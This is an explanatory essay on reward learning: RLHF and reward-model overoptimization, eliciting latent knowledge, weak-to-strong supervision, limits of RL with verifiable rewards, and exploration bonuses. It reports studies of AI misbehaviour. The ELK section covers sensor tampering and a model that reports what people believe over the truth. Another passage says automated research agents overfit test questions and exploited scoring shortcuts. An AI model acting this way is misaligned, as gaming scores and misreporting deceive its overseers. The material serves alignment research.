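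*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) does not need human rankings. The method copies the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. Neither method has a general guarantee. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a set of demonstrations for which every reward that T-REX could learn leaves the agent at least a fixed amount short of the best behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same ranking, and some favour the wrong behaviour once the agent goes beyond the best example.

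### Learning from people's judgements

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. If an agent makes three independent attempts at a problem, each with a 60% chance of being right, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. A judge who recognises right answers can then pick a correct attempt, while a majority vote among the three attempts is right only 64.8% of the time.

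Developers of chat assistants use people's judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps.

1. A language model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the better ones.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices.
3. The language model learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that get high scores.

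The reward model usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. T-REX uses the same formula, with the total reward of a run in place of the score. The trained reward model can score answers that no person has read, so the language model can train on far more answers than people would have time to judge.

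Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human comparisons, says that to be relied on, a judge should be more capable than the agent and better informed about whether the agent's action is good. The agent's best estimate of what the judge will approve is then also its best estimate of what is good.

A judge more capable than the agent may still know too little to evaluate its work. Suppose an agent has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. Judging is harder than copying in this case, because the agent needs to look at only one picture, while the judge would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. Christiano suggests letting the judge see how the agent arrived at its action. This would be easy if the agent had looked the picture up and much harder if it had memorised it.

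An agent can surpass a judge who doesn't meet Christiano's condition, as long as the judge recognises improvements. The condition matters when we want to be sure that further training will keep improving the agent's work, not just make it more impressive to the judge.

### When a higher score no longer means a better answer

The reward model only approximates the judges, and it makes errors of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained hard to raise its score from a reward model. Human judgements of every answer would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels.

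They then optimised answers for the proxy score in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The other was to train the language model by reinforcement learning, with the proxy score as the reward. With both methods, the gold score first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

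To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the starting score set to zero, the gold score R followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

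where α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. With reinforcement learning, all the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per request, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

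Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. An answer may get a high score because it is good or because the error raised its score. If quality and error vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than the average answer. But this kind of error would only slow the improvement.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy must err in some other way. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If the longer answers were better among those the judge compared, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. The language model then writes ever longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

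Larger proxies and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not raise the gold score at any given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If training has k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

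Gao and colleagues' experiments show a limit of the objective, because the policy that scores best on the proxy is not the one that scores best on the gold model. The experiments can't show a limit of judgement, since anything the gold model scores highly counts as good. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of the work. Human judges would add a second source of error, so real quality could peak even earlier.

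*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers, so human error was again absent. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

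*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy can safely move given the comparisons used to train its reward model, a question earlier work often left out. It treats the amount of preference data and the distance from the starting policy as separate budgets. Its results are theoretical, and it leaves accurate scaling laws to later work.

### Reporting the truth or what people believe

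A model may also have information that its judges need, and training may fail to make the model report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering, because tampering affects what the cameras will show, but people who look only at the predicted images can't detect it.

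An obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions in cases where people know the answer. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the question is whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. The model could learn to answer in either of two ways.

- A direct translator reports what the model's own information implies about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the camera images would believe, and reports that.

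If the diamond is in place and the camera shows it, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer yes when asked whether it is there. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the human simulator still answers yes but the direct translator answers no. The two give the same answer and earn the same reward whenever people's beliefs are right. If the training data includes cases that people mislabelled because of the camera image, the human simulator matches their labels and the direct translator is marked wrong.

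Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even a list of answers without mistakes doesn't teach a model to give the true answer rather than the one the questioner believes. ARC considered rewarding answers that vary more, since a model that simulates a human's answers should give the same one whenever the images look the same. But a model could earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the images.

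On this argument, the reward may be the same for both ways of answering, so the outcome depends on which one the model learns more easily. This does not establish that models will learn to simulate people. A model that must predict the camera images may already represent what happened to the diamond, but a model trained on human writing also has plenty of practice at predicting what people would say.

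### Weak supervisors and strong students

The most important experiment would have people train a system far more capable than themselves, but nobody can run it yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute in which a small language model, instead of people, trained a more capable model.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, including some it got wrong. This model is the weak supervisor.
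2. They trained a much larger model on those labels. This model is the strong student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

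The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but how much depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
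| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of intermediate models |
| Predicting which answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Further training on the task's text without labels |

On the language questions, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students.

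For chess puzzles, the researchers trained a model slightly larger than the supervisor on the supervisor's labels, used that model to label examples for the next larger one, and repeated this up to the largest. This worked well, but preliminary tests showed only small gains on the language questions and none in predicting preferences. The poor results on preferences matter most for RLHF, because a reward model has to predict preferences.

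The student can outperform its supervisor because training on text before the experiment gave it most of the abilities it needs, and the weak labels mainly show which task to apply them to. Unlike the maze agent that finds a panel, it doesn't have to learn something nobody knew. The ceiling measures only what the strong model can do with correct labels.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved and then got worse during a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. With unlimited data, ordinary training on the weak labels should eventually produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the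 mistakes than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why a superhuman system might be harder to supervise than the strong models in their experiment. Human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because a system trained on human writing has seen so much human behaviour. This would make the human simulator that ARC worries about more likely. The strong models had also read many examples of people doing the experiment's tasks well, while no such examples would exist for superhuman performance.

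### Later tests of weak supervision

Researchers have since repeated the experiment on smaller, publicly available models. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), the PGR exceeded 100% when GPT-2-medium supervised the somewhat larger GPT-2-large on science questions, which means the student did better than the same model trained on correct labels. But when very small models learned from easy questions and then labelled hard ones for much larger students, improving the supervisors did not improve the students. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also reports larger gains when the two models are close in size.

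A high PGR between similar models can be misleading, because dividing by a small gap magnifies chance differences. In an example from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor solved 11.4% of 500 mathematics problems and the ceiling was 19.6%. The standard error of a score near 20% on 500 problems is about 1.8 percentage points, more than a fifth of that 8.2-point gap.

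Theoretical work explains some of these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly is therefore not guaranteed any gain. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor's mistakes harm the student only if the student's main internal features can express them. It is less clear whether this protection extends to a supervisor with bad aims. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a student could learn those aims too, but the researchers had no suitable data to test this.

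The highest reported PGR on a hard version of the problem came from automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings. The student had 4 billion parameters and its supervisor half a billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting people's preferences between chat answers, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

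The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test questions. Some also found shortcuts in the data and the scoring system that did not involve learning from a weak supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. A better test is whether the methods work on other tasks. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but the second best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse.

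Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's opinion. The improvement was half a point, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suspect the problem was their simple way of obtaining the model's opinion, and they tested only this one method.

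Even if a method worked at every scale, the experiment would still differ from supervising a superhuman system in one way. The agents could tell which ideas were improvements because the scoring system had the correct answers, but people would have no such answers for tasks beyond their ability to judge.

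## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond what they already knew?

Some tasks don't need people to judge the work. In mathematics and programming, a computer can compare a language model's final answer with the known answer, or run the model's code against a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. A correct solution gets the same reward whether it is strange or familiar, so the reward largely avoids the limit of human judgement.

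Reinforcement learning is still limited by search, because it can only reinforce solutions that the model produces, and the model starts with habits it learned from human writing. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the base model's abilities more reliably (the base model is the model before reinforcement learning).

### Learning from groups of answers

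Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It treats each problem in four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers, say 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is r minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

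If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is about 3.87 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens when all 16 are right, but then the model has little left to learn about the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model most needs to learn from problems just beyond its ability, but those problems are the most likely to provide no training signal.

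If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one success. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.16%, or one group in 625. Larger groups help, but at that rate even a group of 1,000 answers contains a success less than 10% of the time.

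### Counting the attempts

Researchers often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right, to measure what a model can do at all. For a single problem, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the model's success rate on one attempt, or pass@1. A model with a pass@1 of 1% has a pass@256 of about 92%. If training raises its pass@1 to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but it has not gained the ability to solve that problem, because it could already solve it given enough attempts.

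In practice, researchers estimate pass@k from a larger number of answers, n, of which c are right. The estimate is the chance that a random selection of k answers includes a right one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If 2 of 10 answers are right, the estimated pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Pass@k can also make an old ability look new. If a base model solves a problem in 0.01% of attempts, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), so the problem would usually count as unsolvable. If training raised the success rate to 1%, the problem would usually count as solved, although the base model would have had an even chance of solving it within about 7,000 attempts. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so no value of k separates what it can't do from what it does very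 rarely.

### Evidence that base models could already do it

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of problems, from school exercises to AIME 2024, a hard American competition. They also tested programming and mathematics with images.

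They report the same pattern in all three areas. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

To follow the change over time, Yue and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentages solved.

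| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 821 problems, the first-attempt success rate nearly tripled, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. On AIME 2024, another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems within the sampling limit, while the base model solved those 19 and four more.

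Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the base model and stays within its bounds. They measured, for only two problems, how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it readily writes solutions of that kind. The trained models' answers varied less than the base models', but making them more random did not close the gap.

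By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. So the base model could learn more, but the extra ability came from the stronger model.

Yue and colleagues argue that a language model's earlier training both helps and limits it. There are so many possible texts that a model starting from random words would practically never find a correct solution, whereas AlphaGo Zero had few enough options to start with random moves. Training on human writing gives the model a usable starting point, but then nearly everything it tries resembles what it has read.

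The evidence that training narrows a model's abilities is less consistent than Yue and colleagues suggest. They compared six training algorithms on the same small model. At k = 256, three of the six trained models scored above the base model on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. The differences were small, at most 1.2 points, but they better fit the view that a short period of training leaves pass@256 roughly unchanged than the view that it always lowers it.

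Counting right answers can also mislead, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and hundreds of attempts give it many chances to be lucky. Yue and colleagues checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand and usually found at least one with valid reasoning for each problem. On the hardest school exercises that each model solved, they found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained one.

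Even so, one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two mistakes that cancel. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and its answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, so a stricter examiner might still give most of the marks. But the solution gets full credit under pass@k, and this leniency probably helps base models more than trained ones, since base models make more careless errors. Cai and colleagues cite other work that takes the reasoning into account and reaches a more favourable view of reinforcement learning.

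### Training for longer

The run in the table was too short to be a good test of discovery. Each step used 128 problems with 8 answers each. Over 450 steps, this comes to about 230 attempts at each of the 2,000 training problems, slightly fewer than the 256 attempts the base model got in the test. A model trained this little will rarely find a solution that its base model couldn't have found in 256 tries. Training on the easier problems could still have taught the model something general that made the hard ones solvable, but apparently it didn't.

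Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training first narrows a model's abilities and may later widen them. They consider a single choice, such as which word comes next. The model gives each option a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. In one update, the expected change in the score of option v is proportional to

π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

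where π is an option's probability, A is its advantage, and the sum runs over all the other options u. If the advantage is simply the option's average reward minus the overall average, the formula reduces to π(v) · A(v). Training therefore does little for an option that the model rarely chooses, however good it is.

Suppose the model has three ways to begin a solution. It chooses a bad one 50% of the time, which never leads to the right answer. It chooses a familiar one 49.9% of the time, which works 60% of the time. It chooses a better one only 0.1% of the time, which works 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.30, so the familiar option has an advantage of 0.30 and the better one 0.60. The push that training gives each option is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so training pushes the familiar option up about 250 times as hard as the better one.

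Later, the bad option has almost disappeared. If the better option still has its 0.1% probability, the average reward is now just above 0.60. The familiar option is then slightly worse than average, so training begins to shift probability from it to the better one. Yao and colleagues call the first stage exploitation and the second exploration.

The second stage may never arrive, because the model tries the better option only once in a thousand attempts and, with a limited number of samples, can lose it altogether in the first stage. If the familiar option always led to the right answer, the reward would not favor switching, even to a method that would also solve harder problems. How long the first stage lasts depends on the starting probabilities, which developers don't know in advance. Yao and colleagues' account is therefore compatible with a falling pass@256 after 450 steps, whether or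 not it later recovers.

The best-known evidence that a model's range of solutions widens later in training is *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to Yao and colleagues, *ProRL* attributes earlier negative results to training that stopped too soon, and finds that longer training lets a model reach new kinds of solution. Liu and colleagues trained for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. But their "base model" had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, not only from human text.

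Yao and colleagues also suggest training only on answers with a negative advantage. This makes the model less likely to repeat its mistakes without concentrating it so strongly on one successful method. In their experiments, this approach performed competitively and preserved more of the base model's variety, which should help if training continues for a long time.

### Choosing and combining known methods

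A commercial base model is trained on so much text that nobody can say exactly which methods it has already learned. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented form of arithmetic with eleven numbers, whose names are scrambled differently in every problem. In some problems, the model must find the result of applying a series of operations to a starting number. In others, it must find the starting number from the operations and the result. Working forwards suits the first kind, and undoing the operations one by one suits the second.

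Researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model to solve problems of two to five steps, using only forward solutions for some copies, only backward solutions for others, and a mixture for the rest. All scored about 80% on problems of that length. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps and rewarded only correct answers.

| Solutions the model had learned from | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
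|---|---|
| Forward only | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 50% |
| Both | At least 95% |

The models that had seen both methods chose between them at random at first, but reinforcement learning quickly taught them to match the method to the problem. The models that had seen only one method became better at it, but their search never found the other, although it would have earned much more reward.

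The experiment was small, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for at most 1,000 steps, and a penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting policy. The results held when Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the training settings, but a larger model might well learn to undo an addition on its own.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue more optimistically that models can acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. They first taught a model simple functions that change a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. For example, if g repeats a word and f reverses it, g turns "no" into "nono" and f turns that into "onon". After practising with pairs of functions, the model also improved on longer chains that it had never practised.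 Ordinary training on written solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports the earlier finding, using 24 of the same functions and adding ten ways of directing a string from one function to another. Reinforcement learning again improved performance on chains of various lengths, but in the paper's explanation, the improvement depends partly on worked examples of combinations that the model had seen before reinforcement learning began.

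The approach also works on real mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes a quantity in the second. Models of several sizes trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. One reason may be that a model is unlikely to get the final answer right without solving the first problem, so a single reward at the end also teaches it to solve that problem.

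Krishnamurthy and colleagues count composition as an improvement of an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues count it as a new skill. Both descriptions fit the experiments. Dietterich's knowledge level can't be used to choose between them, because everything that follows logically from the two functions counts as already known at that level. For whether an agent can go beyond what its designer knows, it matters more that Yuan and colleagues could themselves work out every chain that the model solved.

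In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) also looked for new abilities inside the network. They studied attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. When a model learned from written solutions, many additional heads became active and most stayed active. With GRPO, only a few additional heads became active, and they switched on and off as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues infer that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways.

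This is weak evidence against new abilities, because combining old skills in a new way might also need only a few changes. It is also unclear how well the method identifies the heads that matter for reasoning. When Park and colleagues switched off the supposed reasoning heads in a model with 7 billion parameters, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0% to 53.3%.

### Supplying the first success

If a model never solves a problem, a developer can help it solve the problem for the first time and then continue with reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues do this in three rounds. In each round, they let the model try every training problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs. For 20 to 43 problems near the limit of the model's ability, they train it to copy full solutions written by a teacher model. They then continue reinforcement learning on a hard selection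 of problems that still includes enough problems the model can solve.

The tests covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average across three sets of competition problems, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the extra help lowered it by 0.5 points. This gain means the method did more than make already frequent solutions more frequent.

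The averages make the results look clearer than they are, because the base models scored surprisingly badly. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, while Park and colleagues report 30% for a DeepSeek model less than a fifth of the size. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% on MATH500 for the same Qwen2.5 base model that scores 17.7% here. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the available space and format answers correctly, if the base models often failed to do so.

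Cai and colleagues also report that 226 of the 538 problems the base models had failed became solvable. But for one of the five models, they count 86 initially unsolved problems, while that model's pass@256 scores imply only 53. With the Qwen3 model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 by 4.7 to 24.4 points, depending on the test, and beat the new method on two of the three tests.

Cai and colleagues used few teacher solutions, but they chose them for the problems where the model was stuck. They don't report a run that used the solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from copying. Their method gets around the limit of search by bringing in outside knowledge, which works well, but only for problems that a teacher can already solve.

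Much of the wider dispute comes from measurement. Whether a model has "new" abilities depends on the number of attempts it gets, whether lucky answers count, whether the base model knows the expected format, and whether a combination of old skills counts as new. Other differences are real effects of training, such as its duration, the difficulty of the problems, and the variety of methods the model has seen beforehand. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that standard training, on standard problems and for a few hundred steps, mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but they are poor evidence for a permanent limit. Yue and colleagues themselves call for better exploration and longer interaction with an environment.

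### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and human examples of reasoning

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct answers and use of the required format. During training, the model's solutions became longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work.

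DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that they made this decision because they suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model explores. This is the general worry about strongly encoded signals, applied to language models. The model's success doesn't confirm their suspicion, but it does show that a model can learn to reason well without a separate stage of human examples. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, DeepSeek's base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning. Yue and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that base models already tended to check their work.

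The arithmetic experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggests a more specific version of the hypothesis, that the harm may come from examples that are too uniform, whoever wrote them. Examples of a single method held the model back, but showing it a second method, which also came from the designers, solved the problem. A designer who knows several good methods may therefore do better to add variety than to remove the examples. This does not help if the designer has never thought of the best method.

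DeepSeek also found that R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages. For its main release, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on a small number of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning.

### Results that nobody had in advance

A test with known answers can't show that a model has discovered something unknown to people. AlphaProof is a better test case than most because a proof checker can verify its proofs without an answer key. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into its formal language. The organisers already had proofs, so these were not new theorems, but AlphaProof had to find its proofs without seeing theirs.

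AlphaProof also had a way to handle problems on which every attempt fails. During the competition, it generated variations of a difficult problem, trained on the ones it proved, and continued until it could prove the original. The easier variations gave it successes to learn from, as the teacher's solutions did in Cai and colleagues' experiment, but AlphaProof produced these successes itself.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has found new results. People give it a starting program and an automatic way to score programs. Language models propose changes, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard comparison, Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice, needs 49. Anyone can check the result by working out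 the algebra, without having to trust the system.

AlphaEvolve's success shows that a system that builds on its own results can go beyond what its language models would reach in independent attempts. Suppose a discovery requires ten successive changes, each of which the model proposes 1% of the time. The probability that it makes all ten in a single attempt is one in 10²⁰. If the score rises after each correct change and the system keeps that change, it needs an average of 100 attempts per change, or 1,000 in total. The language models did not learn during the search, however, so AlphaEvolve's success doesn't show that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do.

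Reinforcement learning can accumulate improvements in the same way, since each update changes what the model tries next. A base model's pass@k is measured from independent attempts, so it can't show how far a long period of training might go. But the calculation depends on the score rising at every step. If the first nine changes don't raise the score until the tenth is in place, the score provides no basis for keeping any of them, and the odds are again one in 10²⁰.

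## How can an agent be rewarded for exploring, and how well does it work?

Suppose an agent must make 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and gets a reward only if all 20 are right. If it chooses at random, it succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) episodes. Every other episode earns zero, so even a perfect outcome reward gives the agent nothing to learn from for a very long time. A ten-step discovery whose score rises only at the last step poses the same problem.

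Suppose that a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start and ends the episode, and that the agent also gets a small reward for reaching any point it hasn't reached before. Only the right option at each point leads somewhere new, so only that option can earn the small reward. An agent that remembered the result of every choice would make at most one mistake at each of the 20 points, so it would succeed within 21 episodes. The designer could add this reward without knowing which options were right.

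Rewarding novelty works here because the environment has so few places to reach. If both options always led somewhere new, there would be more than a million possible endings, all equally unfamiliar. Even an agent that never visited the same ending twice would need about 524,000 episodes on average to find the rewarded one. A reward for novelty helps most when mistakes lead back to familiar situations.

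### A second source of reward

The agent can compute such a reward from its own experience, without knowing how well it is doing at the task. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward and usually add it to the ordinary, or extrinsic, reward:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

The number β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

An added reward of this kind generally doesn't have the form required by Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, so it can change which policy is best, as the designer's bonuses did in the maze with two corridors.

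The added term should therefore fade as the agent learns its environment, so that the extrinsic reward eventually determines what the agent does. Some intrinsic rewards fade by themselves. With others, the developer has to lower β on a schedule, which means guessing how long it takes to explore unknown places. If β falls too early, the agent returns to its earlier behavior before it has found anything.

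### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

β · r_int = β/√N(s)

With β at 1, the first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The formula uses a square root because the error in an average of N observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore large where the agent's estimates are still unreliable.

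In the maze with the swinging panel, this bonus could make the agent much more likely to get through. After 10,000 runs along the familiar route, the agent earns only 0.01 for reaching the square beside the panel. But it has never seen the panel moved a third of the way, so the first push earns 1. The second push also earns 1, and the third takes the agent through. The bonus gives the agent a reason to make all three pushes, whereas an agent that relies on occasional random moves would get through on one visit in 64,000.

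The calculation assumes that the agent's state includes the position of the panel. If the designer counts only visits to squares, pushing the panel leaves the agent on a square it has visited often, and it earns a larger bonus by walking to one it has visited less. So a count bonus doesn't require the designer to know the shortcut, but it requires a description of the environment that distinguishes the steps towards the shortcut.

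In a video game, counting fails for a different reason, which is that the agent rarely sees exactly the same image twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Marc Bellemare and colleagues, replaces the count with a pseudo-count. A model learns how probable each image is, given the images so far. Suppose it gives an image the probability ρ, and a higher probability ρ′ after training on that image once more. If the model worked like a counter that had seen the image N times in n observations, then

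ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises its probability from 0.0100 to 0.0120, the pseudo-count is about 5, whereas a rise to only 0.0101 gives a pseudo-count of about 99. An image that the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains that the formula requires a model that never gives an image a lower probability after being trained on that image. The model also determines which images are treated as similar. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a later version that calculates pseudo-counts from features of the image instead of the whole image.

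Researchers have tested many of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player looks for keys and treasure in a maze of rooms full of deadly obstacles. The player may need to make hundreds of correct moves between one reward and the next, and an agent that moves at random escapes the first room only once in several million steps. Bellemare's agent, which used pseudo-counts, explored 15 rooms, and its best score was 6,600 points.

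### Rewarding wrong predictions

An agent can also judge how familiar a situation is by how well it predicts what happens next. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors, an idea now called curiosity. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, introduced a widely used version that repeats four steps.

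1. A network φ turns the current image x into a short list of features.
2. A second network f predicts the features of the next image from the current situation and the agent's action a.
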